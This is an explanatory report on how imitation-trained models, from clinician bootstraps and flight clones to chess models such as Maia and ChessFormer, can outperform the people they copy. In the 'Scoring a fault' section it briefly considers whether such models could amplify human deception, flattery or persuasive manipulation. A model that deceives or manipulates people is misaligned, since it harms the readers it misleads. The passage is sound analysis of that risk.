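# When a model trained to imitate many flawed people goes beyond all of them

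## What it means to go beyond the people imitated

Imitation learning trains a model on a record of what people or other programs have done. Given a situation, the model has to predict the next action, and it is not told whether that action was a good one. Researchers also call the method behavioural cloning, and they have tried it on chess, robots and self-driving cars. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, begin the same way, by learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of human writing. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning, so work on models that copy chess moves can inform work on models that copy sentences. The people or programs in the record are the *demonstrators*. Research papers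 usually call them "experts", even when they are weak amateurs.

A model trained to imitate many people can outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the games of weak and middling chess players, and some of the models played better than every one of those players. They named this effect *transcendence*. Roughly, it works because different people make different mistakes, and choosing the most common move removes many of them, a process usually called *denoising*. It is harder to settle whether the same process also strengthens faults that people share, such as a readiness to deceive, and the answer depends a good deal on which comparison one makes.

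### From predictions to a mixture

During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next step. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the step that actually followed, so a confident wrong prediction incurs a large penalty. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) expresses this ideal as the number of times a given token follows a context in the training text, divided by the number of times the context occurs. If a phrase occurs 1,000 times and the same word follows it 700 times, the ideal predictor gives that word a probability of 70%.

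Those 1,000 occurrences come from many hands, and the predictor does not need to know whose. What it learns is a pooled distribution, the *mixture*. With k demonstrators who contribute equally, the mixture's probability for a choice y is

mixture(y) = [f₁(y) + f₂(y) + … + fₖ(y)] / k

where fᵢ(y) is the probability that demonstrator i makes that choice in that situation. As Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a language model learns to mimic a group, with all its differing abilities and biases, and not a person. On the internet the shares are far from equal, since lawyers write more about law than other people do, but equal shares are enough to see the basic effect.

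Real models only approximate the ideal. Izzo compared Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with the frequencies in their training text. The test sample was balanced by phrase length and frequency, and on about 20% of it the model and the frequencies matched almost perfectly. Agreement generally improved with size and with more training, but a long tail of large mismatches remained. The models did surprisingly badly on common phrases that people continue in many different ways, which is where a mixture of disagreeing demonstrators matters most. The ratio is undefined for a context that never occurred in the training text, so the model has to generalise there. The mixture is therefore an idealisation, useful for reasoning about single choices. Zhang and colleagues openly adopt it as one, and their theory assumes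 unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution.

### Five players and one good move

Suppose five chess players repeatedly face the same position. Each plays the good move 40% of the time and one particular blunder the other 60%, and no two players share a blunder. In the mixture of their moves, the good move still has a 40% share, because all five play it equally often. Each blunder has a share of only 12%, a fifth of 60%, because only one of the five players makes it.

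Each of these players chooses a blunder more often than the good move, but when their choices are pooled, the good move is more than three times as common as any single blunder.

To say who plays better, we need to score the moves. A *reward* does this by assigning a number to each combination of situation and output. Here the good move earns 1 and a blunder 0, which gives every player an average reward of 0.4. We use the reward only to compare the model with its demonstrators, not to train it, and training in fact discourages a higher reward here. A model that gives the good move a probability of 90% instead of 40% would play better chess, but it would be overconfident as a predictor of these five people. If we count only whether the good move is played, its average penalty would be about 1.42, against 0.67 for a model that matches the true frequency.

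A model that imitates faithfully and samples its moves from the learned probabilities therefore finds the good move 40% of the time, as often as the people it copies. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model cannot beat the best demonstrator when the demonstrators contribute equal shares of the data. The improvement comes from changing how the model picks its moves.

The *temperature* setting does this. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) gives the standard form, which raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperature 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so squaring takes the good move from 0.40 to 0.16 and each of the five blunders from 0.12 to 0.0144. The blunders now add up to 0.072 and all six moves to 0.232, so the good move's share is 0.16/0.232,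 or about 69%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely move approaches 1. Always choosing the most likely option is called *greedy decoding*, and in this position it picks the good move every time.

| Temperature | Good move | Each of the five blunders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 15% |
| 1 (learned probabilities) | 40% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 0.8% |
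| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

In their theory, Zhang and colleagues use a formula with the exponential of each probability instead of a power. This gives different values in the middle of the range but the same choice in the limit.

This result requires both the pool and the low temperature. A model trained on only one of the five players would assign a 60% probability to the blunder and 40% to the good move, so greedy decoding would make it blunder every time, which is worse than the player it copied. The example is also favorable because no two players share a blunder. If all five made the same one, greedy decoding would choose the blunder.

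Researchers who run their own models can set the temperature as they like, but users of the leading commercial models increasingly cannot. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warned that lower values might cause looping or worse reasoning, although earlier models had often benefited from adjustment. From Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards, Google ignores the setting, and it plans to return an error in later models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests.

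After the imitation stage, companies put these models through *post-training*, for instance reinforcement learning from human ratings or from checked answers. This changes the probabilities themselves, so the models no longer produce the raw mixture of human writing. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, work on improving capabilities increasingly concentrates on this later stage. A result about a finished chatbot is therefore weak evidence about imitation unless someone has separated the effects of the two stages. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) still counts training as imitation when paid raters write answers for a model to copy, though the model then imitates a narrower group of people. When the raters instead judge the model's own answers, the model learns how people rate text, which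 may differ a lot from how they write it.

### Four standards of "superhuman"

It usually matters which people the model has to beat, though it didn't in the chess example because everyone was equally good. Cunningham distinguishes four standards, called weak, medium, strong and super-strong. In the formulas below, a is the correct answer to a question, m is the model's answer, hᵢ is person i's answer, and E is the average over questions.

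| Standard | The model does at least as well as | Condition on the model's error, E[(a − m)²] |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person | at most the average over people of E[(a − hᵢ)²] |
| Medium | the averaged answer | at most E[(a − average of all hᵢ)²] |
| Strong | the best person | at most the smallest E[(a − hᵢ)²] of any person |
| Super-strong | the best person on each question | at most E[smallest (a − hᵢ)² on that question] |

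The weak and medium standards sound alike but are quite different. If the correct answer is 100 and two people guess 90 and 110, each has a squared error of 100, and so does the average person, but the average of their guesses is exactly right. In general, the squared error of the averaged answer equals the average squared error minus the variance of the guesses. Averaging therefore helps more when people disagree more, and the averaged answer never has a larger squared error than the average person.

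Averaging can also give a worse answer than the best person. If two people guess 100 and 120 and one of them is exactly right, the averaged answer of 110 is off by 10. The harder target is whichever is more accurate, the averaged answer or the best person, and that varies from case to case. This is why Cunningham notes that nobody can rank the medium and strong standards against each other.

The super-strong standard is never easier than the strong one, because the model may have to match a different person on every question. For example, a hydrologist may be right about water and an entomologist right about insects, while each is hopeless on the other's subject. A model that is right on nine questions in ten across both subjects beats either of them overall, but falls short of a panel on which the right specialist always answers. Cunningham argues that removing noise and combining expertise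 can take an imitator past the first three standards, but that the fourth needs something more, such as using several people's knowledge to infer an answer that none of them had. That seems slightly too strict, since if the true value is 100, averaging guesses of 90 and 110 gives a better answer than either. But Cunningham's claim looks right for a large crowd, where somebody's guess will usually, by luck, be closer to the truth than the average is.

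Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as the strong standard with one small change, which is that a tie does not count. The model's average reward must be higher than that of the best single demonstrator. Abreu and colleagues use the same definition, as does the rest of this report. By this test, the five-player model does not transcend at temperature 1, where it only ties the best demonstrator, but it does at temperature 0.5.

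How far a model appears to surpass people can depend on the standard of comparison. Cunningham describes a 2023 experiment in which Koivisto and Grassini asked the language model GPT-4 and people recruited online for original uses of everyday objects such as a rope or a candle. Human judges scored GPT-4 about one standard deviation above the average participant. The gap was smaller when the comparison used only each participant's best idea.

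All four standards also need a correct answer, or at least a score, that consists of more than what people say. An ordinary sentence has hardly any correct meaning apart from what people take it to mean. A model interpreting one can therefore beat individuals by being more consistent than they are, but it cannot be right where people in general are wrong. Chess does not have this problem, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from chess.

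### Scoring a fault

A high reward need not be desirable under this definition. Zhang and colleagues require only that a reward be a number and that, in any given situation, not every output score the same. The same comparison works if the reward gives a point for every move that loses the queen, or for every letter that flatters its reader. With one point per blunder, each of the five players averages 0.6 and the greedy model averages 0, so the model scores below all of its demonstrators.

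When the score measures a fault, the "best" demonstrator is the one who shows that fault most, and a model must exceed that person to transcend the group. If five letter-writers flatter in 10, 20, 20, 30 and 50% of their letters, a model that flatters in 40% is well above their average of 26%. Its readers may have good reason to object, but it has not transcended the five, because one of them flatters more. Transcendence is even harder to reach for deception, because human writing includes the work of practised swindlers. A model that deceives more than the typical author may still deceive far less than they do.

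A model can exceed its demonstrators on a trait in two ways, which call for different evidence. *Amplification in rate* means the model shows the behaviour more often than any demonstrator. If everyone in an office ends between half and two thirds of their emails with "Kind regards" and otherwise varies the closing, a greedy model trained on those emails may end every email that way, even though no single email is warmer than the ones people wrote. *Amplification in degree* means a single output is stronger or more skilled than anything the demonstrators produced. For example, a model trained on wedding guests' toasts might write one that is funnier than the best toast any of them has given.

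Measuring rate only requires scoring each output 0 or 1 and counting over many outputs. Measuring degree requires a graded score and a check of the highest-scoring outputs. An average reward can hide the difference. Suppose the most persuasive fundraiser in a group writes letters that average 5 out of 10, with an occasional 9, and a model writes letters that all score 6. The model has transcended the group on average persuasiveness, but that fundraiser's best letters are still more persuasive than any of the model's. The model is a reason to worry about large amounts of competent manipulation, but not, so far, about a message of unprecedented persuasive power.

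Over a single choice, greedy decoding can only make the model pick an option more often, because the mixture already contains that option. Over a series of choices, the distinction between doing something more often and doing something new is less clear. If each of the five players finds the good move in 40% of positions, each will find ten in a row about once in 10,000 attempts, while the greedy model does it every time. Some player would have chosen each of those moves, but hardly any player will ever play the whole sequence. Zhang and colleagues present their chess result as the removal of errors, and offer no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise.

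## Juries, clinicians and pilots: the effect before neural networks, 1785 to 1992

The idea that a group can be right more often than any of its members is much older than machine learning. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a jury reaches the correct verdict by majority vote. Around 1970 psychologists found a related effect in individuals, when a simple formula that copied a clinician's judgments was often more accurate than the clinician. By the early 1990s computer scientists were building programs that copied pilots in a flight simulator, and they reported that the programs flew smoothly, without the pilots' slips.

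### The jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, such as guilty or not guilty. An odd number n of jurors vote on it. Each juror is right with probability p, and the votes are independent, so one juror's mistake tells us nothing about the others. The majority is right if at least (n + 1)/2 jurors are right, and the probability of that is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (n + 1)/2 to n

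where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j jurors out of n. If p is above one half, this probability rises as the jury grows and approaches 1. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0.

With 25 jurors who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time. With 101 jurors, the figures are about 98% and 2%.

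The jury of 25 transcends its members, since each is right 60% of the time and the majority is right 85% of the time. A model that imitates jurors could do the same. Suppose it learns from an enormous number of such votes, and every juror has a 60% chance of being right on every question. The correct answer then has a 60% share of the mixture, so greedy decoding always picks it. If each juror had only a 40% chance of being right, greedy decoding would always be wrong. For the five chess players, 40% was enough because each had a different blunder. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every mistaken vote goes to it, and the correct answer needs more than half the votes.

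The theorem also depends heavily on the jurors' independence. Suppose that in a fifth of all trials a forged document misleads every juror, and that in the other trials each juror is right 75% of the time. Each juror is still right 60% of the time overall, but no jury, however large, can be right in more than 80% of trials.

Jurors may also differ in ability. *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked by Accuracy* gives each expert a separate accuracy, in a setting that covers election polls and weather forecasts as well as jurors' opinions. A majority can then do worse than its best member. If one juror is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority is right about 79% of the time, which is better than the jurors' average of 70% but worse than the best juror alone.

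### Copying one clinician at a time

A vote removes mistakes that differ from person to person. One person's judgments also vary with boredom, fatigue or illness, so a clinician who sees the same case twice may rate it differently. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether one could remove this variation without knowing the correct answers.

The data came from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had collected the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each profile had 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. All the patients had a clear diagnosis, with just under half diagnosed as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience to rate every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg measured each psychologist's accuracy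 by the correlation between these ratings and the actual diagnoses. This correlation, called *validity*, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

For each psychologist, Goldberg then fitted a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings, without using the true diagnoses. This is imitation learning with one demonstrator and a very simple model. A regression predicts the average rating for a given profile, while greedy decoding picks the most common choice, but both discard the variation among individual judgments. Psychologists called the method "bootstrapping".

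Goldberg also created a "composite judge" by averaging the 29 ratings of each profile, and fitted a model to that as well.

| | Validity of the judge | Validity of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | .39 | .43 |
| Composite of all 29 | .35 | .33 |
| Typical (mean) | .28 | .31 |
| Least accurate | .14 | .16 |

Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. The models were also usually more accurate on patients they had not been fitted to. When Goldberg fitted them on half the profiles and compared them with their judges on the other half, the models were more accurate in 86% of the comparisons. When he fitted them on only a tenth of the profiles, the figure was 72%. The gains were small, however, at about .03 on average, and in two of the seven patient samples the typical judge was more accurate than the model.

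The composite did better than the typical psychologist and the typical model, but not better than the best psychologist. A model fitted to the composite did slightly worse than the composite itself. That model is the study's closest equivalent to a language model trained on many writers, because it imitates the group's pooled judgments. At .33, it meets Cunningham's weak standard but not the strong one, which transcendence requires.

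The most accurate single model, a copy of the judge who ranked third, did beat the most accurate psychologist, by .43 to .39. But nobody could have identified that model without the true diagnoses, and Goldberg intended the method for settings where these are missing. He looked for other signs of a good judge, but neither agreement with the group nor how closely a linear formula fitted the judge's ratings was reliable.

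### When the copy wins

Whether a model beats its judge depends on what the regression throws away. Put the ratings and the diagnoses on a standard scale, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each then splits into a part that a linear formula can predict from the 11 scores and a leftover, both on the same standard scale:

rating = Rₛ × (judge's formula) + √(1 − Rₛ²) × (judge's leftover)

diagnosis = Rₑ × (best formula) + √(1 − Rₑ²) × (diagnosis leftover)

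Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the judge's model. Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best linear formula for predicting them. The leftovers from a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with every score that went into it. The cross terms therefore vanish when we multiply the two lines and take the average, which gives the judge's validity:

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

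G is the correlation between the two formulas and C the correlation between the two leftovers. This is the *lens model equation*. The model of the judge consists of the judge's formula alone, so its validity is G Rₑ. The model therefore beats the judge when

G Rₑ (1 − Rₛ) > C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

The left side is the gain from applying the formula without deviation, and the right side is the loss from discarding the judge's correct deviations. For instance, a psychologist might know that two scores together mean something that neither means alone, which a linear formula cannot express.

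Goldberg's averages for the typical judge were G = .68, Rₑ = .46, Rₛ = .77 and C = .08. These give a gain of about .07 and a loss of about .05, so the model does slightly better than the judge. For the composite judge, G was .72, Rₛ was .89 and C was .13. Averaging 29 people had already removed most of the scatter, and what remained contained more real knowledge. The gain falls to about .04 while the loss stays at about .05, so the model does slightly worse than the composite.

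The same figures show how much error remained after averaging. The composite's formula, applied with perfect consistency, reaches .33, whereas a formula with the best possible weights reaches .46. The .13 gap comes from the weights, because even the average weights of 29 psychologists differed from the best ones. An error that survives averaging is a shared one, and in this study the shared error reduced accuracy more than the typical judge's inconsistency did. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges share misconceptions about a piece of information, a model of those judges will misuse it too.

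### Random weights

Robyn Dawes, a colleague of Goldberg's in Oregon, at first accepted the explanation that a model of a judge keeps the judge's valid principles and drops the effects of headaches and boredom. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) retracted this ("I was wrong") because of a test using formulas that did not imitate any judge.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives average validities for five prediction tasks. For each task, a research assistant made 10,000 formulas by setting the sign of each weight in advance, so that a score known to go with psychosis counted towards psychosis, and then drawing the size of the weight at random. The first task is Goldberg's. In the last, people learned from feedback to estimate values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses by their size, shape and greyness.

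| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

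The random formulas beat the judges on four tasks and tied on the fifth. On three tasks, the random formulas also beat the models of the judges. Formulas that gave every score the same weight did better still on every task.

This works because the exact weights matter little. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at .80. As long as the signs are right, most sets of weights rank people in much the same order. Dawes concluded that models of judges may outperform the judges simply because linear formulas suit this kind of prediction, regardless of who supplied the weights. People still have to know which facts to use and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

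This is a serious objection to the idea that a copy distils its expert's skill. It does less damage to the idea that inconsistency hurts, because a formula with random weights still uses the same weights in every case. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested the two ideas separately. They used records of 847 candidates for management jobs, in three samples. Trained assessors had scored each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Random weights held constant across candidates predicted later job performance about as well as the assessors did in one sample (a correlation of .18 against .17) and much better in the other two (.34 against .16, and .24 against .13). When each candidate got new random weights, the correlations fell by about half, to .09, .16 and .12.

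Inconsistency alone can therefore reduce accuracy considerably. The comparison with the assessors is harder to interpret because each sample pooled the ratings of 23 to 30 of them, so inconsistency there includes differences between assessors as well as variation in each assessor's own judgments.

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, thought that people could apply bootstrapping "blindly" where outcomes are unknown and be confident of an improvement. Later reviews support this on average, but only weakly for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies and found that the models outperformed the people they imitated on 42 of 52 tasks, with a mean gain in validity of .07. The gain was .12 over novices but only .03 over experts, with a 95% confidence interval for experts from −.07 to .10.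 Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, found gains of .11 for novices and .01 for experts across 259 task settings, most of them in laboratories. They attributed the models' general advantage to removing inconsistency.

The gap may exist partly because experts' deviations from a linear formula contain more knowledge than novices' do. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged .17 for experts and .03 for novices, but the two groups mostly worked on different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. A more flexible model could keep some of the knowledge that the linear ones lost.

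The best-known exception is ambiguous. Dawes describes a 1976 study in which Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified about 74% of the firms correctly, and models of their judgments about 72%. But when Goldberg rescaled some lopsided financial ratios and refitted the models, 72% of the refitted models beat the officers they imitated. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, which is better than the officers or the original models did.

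### The clean-up effect

Unlike someone rating a profile, a pilot makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next. In 1990 Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie reported that programs copied from people in a pole-balancing task were less untidy than the people, which they called the *clean-up effect*. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues tried the same approach on a flight simulator in *Learning to Fly* (1992).

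*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the experiment. Three people each flew the same route 30 times. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, made two turns, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. The simulator logged every control movement and the state of the plane a moment earlier, to allow for human reaction time. A flight could produce up to 1,000 logged events, and the 90 flights produced about 90,000.

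The researchers trained a separate autopilot, or clone, for each pilot because the pilots had different styles. For example, a pilot can hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle or by constantly correcting the pitch of the nose. A program that learned each control separately from several pilots might mix parts of both methods and fly badly.

They also split each flight into seven stages and built one decision tree per stage for each of four controls: elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps, for a total of 28 trees per pilot. A decision tree is a series of simple tests that ends in an action. One pilot's take-off tree for the elevator was very short. If the nose was more than 4 degrees above the horizon, the action was to hold the stick level. If the nose was lower and the plane was moving, the action was to pull back hard.

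A tree that grows without limit adds branches for the pilot's slips as well as for sensible actions. *Pruning* cuts off branches near the ends, and each shortened branch gives the most common action among all the moments it covers. This is close to greedy decoding, since the tree chooses what the pilot usually does over a rare, inconsistent action. The team pruned more and more until the clone could no longer control the plane, and kept the smallest trees that still could. According to Bain and Sammut, pruning appeared to remove the effects of inconsistency and inattention, and the resulting rules flew the plane very smoothly.

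Each clone copied one pilot, so the effect did not require more than one person. Pruning removed the pilot's occasional slips and kept their usual behaviour, and theorists have since proved that a model can surpass a single noisy demonstrator in this way. The usual behaviour has to be good, however, because the clone will also copy a consistent mistake, such as always pulling back too hard.

The experiment is weaker evidence than Goldberg's that a copy can beat the person it imitates. Bain and Sammut describe smooth flying but give no score that compares a clone with its pilot. The program that connected the trees to the simulator also set each control to an average of recent commands, which would smooth any clone's flight, cleaned up or not. The team used test flights to choose how much to prune the trees, so the clones benefited from information about good flying that pure imitation does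 not use.

In a more recent study, *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023) pooled recordings of 25 amateurs performing three aerobatic manoeuvres in a simulator. They trained small neural networks on about 150 to 160 examples of each manoeuvre and scored the networks' flights against the human ones. Some networks outperformed many of the human examples. In one manoeuvre, four of the best network's five test runs ranked among the best quarter of the human attempts. But that network was trained on a set that excluded the worst 10% of examples, so some of the human error was removed before training. Five runs per network are also too few for a reliable estimate of its average performance.

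The early clones could also fail completely in situations outside the pilots' recordings. Bain and Sammut trace this to the form of the rules, which link situations directly to actions and do not represent a goal. A clone that drifts into an unfamiliar position cannot work out which action would bring it back. Training with some added disturbance helped somewhat. Pruning may have made the problem worse, since some of the untidy actions it removed were corrections after a lapse of attention, which show how a pilot recovers. Isaac and Sammut, in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, later had their system learn the pilot's goals separately from the skill of reaching them, and it could then reuse what it had learned on a route that included new manoeuvres.

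## Chess models stronger than the players they copied, 2020 to 2024

The flight-simulator researchers had no score that compared a clone with its pilot. Chess supplies one. Every player on Lichess, a free chess site, has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses, and anyone can download the games. Under the standard Elo formula, a player who leads an opponent by d rating points should expect to score

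expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 200 points means about 76% of the points, and a lead of 400 about 91%. Lichess uses a descendant of this system called Glicko-2. In 2020 its average player stood at 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

### Maia and its committees

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, set out to predict the moves people play, which are often not the winning moves. They took the network design of AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, and trained it on human games instead. They produced Maia, a set of nine networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, with bands from 1100 to 1900.

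Most chess programs search, trying out possible continuations before they move. Maia does not, because search made its predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. It plays the move it assigns the highest probability (greedy decoding), and at best this matched the human move 52.9% of the time. About half of human moves differed from the prediction, so there was plenty of variation that pooling many players' moves could remove.

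Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each version of Maia plays above the rating band of the players it was trained to imitate. They compared playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The Maia code page gives the same explanation and uses the phrase "average move", though "most common move" would be more accurate because chess moves can't be averaged the way Goldberg averaged ratings. Zhang and colleagues reported that the network trained on the lowest band, players rated 1100 to 1200, consistently reached about 1500, and that this result was the main inspiration for their own study.

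The effect is doubtful at the upper end. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the blogger jk_182 gave three of the networks 20,552 Lichess puzzles, each with at least 20,000 recorded attempts, and calculated a performance rating for each network.

| | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move correct | 1411 | 1434 | 1435 |
| Whole solution correct | 1336 | 1362 | 1363 |

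The players behind the first and third networks were 800 points apart, but the networks differed by about 25 points. In most positions, either all the networks found the right move or all of them went wrong. jk_182 also noticed that the Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 accounts on Lichess had ratings within 200 points of each other. If Maia 1100 was rated near 1500, Maia 1900 was rated about 1700 at most, which is weaker than the people it copied. The 1500 rating and the 200-point gap come from different dates, so this estimate is rough, but it appears to conflict with the makers' statement that every Maia plays above its band.

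The common mistakes have two possible causes. Players of all levels may fall for the same tempting move, in which case pooling their moves preserves the mistake. Alternatively, the networks, which have the same design and do not search, may be unable to work out a tactic several moves deep, whoever they learned from. Puzzles are particularly likely to expose this second weakness, but there is also some direct evidence for the first cause. Anderson and colleagues report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. Maia plays the move it predicts, so it would make the same blunder in those positions.

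### Training below a cutoff

Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment based on the observation about Maia. They started with about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023 and trained each model only on games whose players were rated below a cutoff. They used cutoffs of 1000, 1300 and 1500, and named the models ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500. A model that earned a rating above its cutoff would have transcended the players it copied.

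A ChessFormer is a small version of the kind of network used in chatbots, with 50 million parameters. It is trained to predict the next character in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", using an alphabet of 32 characters. The researchers gave it no picture of the board, no rules and no player ratings. The records included the result of each game but did not mark individual moves as good or bad.

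To rate the models, the team first needed opponents of known strength, so they had Stockfish 16.1, a free chess engine with adjustable skill levels, play several hundred games on Lichess against three of the Maia accounts. These games gave levels 1, 3 and 5 ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of error between 45 and 59 points. A ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level. It lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

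The team repeated this at temperatures from 0.001, which is practically greedy decoding, to 1.5. At 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached roughly 1500. Elsewhere the paper gives a more cautious figure of about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000, but even at that rating it should score about 93% of the points against the strongest player in its training data. The models beat their cutoffs only at low temperatures, as the paper's theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 only reached about the level of its players.

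These models are modest players by ordinary standards. ChessFormer 1000 learned from players who ranked, by 2020 figures, in roughly the weakest 5% on Lichess, and it became about as good as the average player there.

### A few positions in each game

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether low temperature improves every move slightly or a few moves a lot. They took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. At each of the model's turns, about 38 per game, they drew 100 alternative moves from the same model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish's evaluation to estimate the chance of winning after each move. They did the same at temperature 0.75, so the temperatures could be compared on identical positions.

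| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is in Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 44.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 47.8% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Most positions changed little, but in some the gain was more than 5 points.

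This pattern fits how weak players lose. They play sensibly for a while and then blunder away a piece. A model that samples at temperature 1 does the same. If blunders had a combined probability of 5% on each turn, 86% of games lasting 38 turns would contain at least one. Greedy decoding avoids all of them, as long as a better move is more common in each position.

Even at the lowest temperature, the model still fails to choose Stockfish's top move seven times in ten, and it is weaker than Stockfish level 1.

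Low temperature probably removes some of the model's own errors as well as human ones. A program that has to work out the position from the written moves will sometimes misplace a piece and give some probability to moves that no person would consider or that the rules forbid. People on Lichess cannot make illegal moves, so avoiding them does not correct a human mistake. ChessFormer 1000 is still much stronger than the players it copied, but the improvement between temperature 1 and temperature 0.001 probably overstates how much human error the pooling removed.

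### Diversity and the failure at 1500

The paper attributes the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. On this account, a 1000-rated player is much like a 1500-rated player who makes many scattered mistakes, so removing the mistakes leaves 1500-level chess. But a 1500-rated player lacks some of the knowledge that a 2000-rated player has, and a majority vote among players who all lack it will not produce it.

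To measure diversity, Zhang and colleagues looked at how widely players' choices spread in the same position. If a share p(y) of players choose move y, and the rules allow L moves, then

normalised entropy = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂ L

The normalized entropy is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. With 32 legal moves and players evenly split between two of them, it is 1/5, or 0.2. The team sampled a million games from each of the three datasets, kept the positions with more than 100 recorded choices (about 2,700 to 3,200 per dataset) and averaged their entropy. The average was highest for players rated below 1000, lower for those below 1300 and lowest for those below 1500, which is consistent with the team's explanation.

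Entropy does not depend on which moves are good. In the earlier example of five players, the good move had a 40% share and five different blunders had 12% each. With 32 legal moves, the normalised entropy is about 0.47. If the move with the 40% share were a blunder and the good move were one of the five with 12%, the entropy would be the same, but greedy decoding would blunder every time instead of never. Abreu and colleagues give uncorrelated errors as the condition for denoising, and entropy cannot show whether errors are correlated. Entropy also rises when players divide between two equally sound openings, where there is no error to remove.

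The measure also leaves out much of the middlegame, where many games between weak players are decided. After about move 16 most positions in the data are unique, so the average covers openings, the beginning of the middlegame and some endgames.

With only three cutoffs, anything that changes steadily with rating would fit the results as well as entropy does. All three models finished near 1500, so a rival explanation is that a text model of this size cannot play much better than that. A later test counts against a hard limit. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, played 1,000 games each with ChessFormer 1500 and with Chess-GPT, a text model of the same size whose training games had no rating limit. ChessFormer 1500 scored 1733 and Chess-GPT 1873, on a scale set by Stockfish that does not correspond to Lichess ratings. So a text model of this size can be stronger than ChessFormer 1500, although the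 two may differ in more than their training data.

In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) further trained all three ChessFormers on grandmasters' games. Models that started with a higher rating cutoff ended up slightly stronger, so the extra games up to 1500 apparently helped, but much less than 500 points of human skill would suggest.

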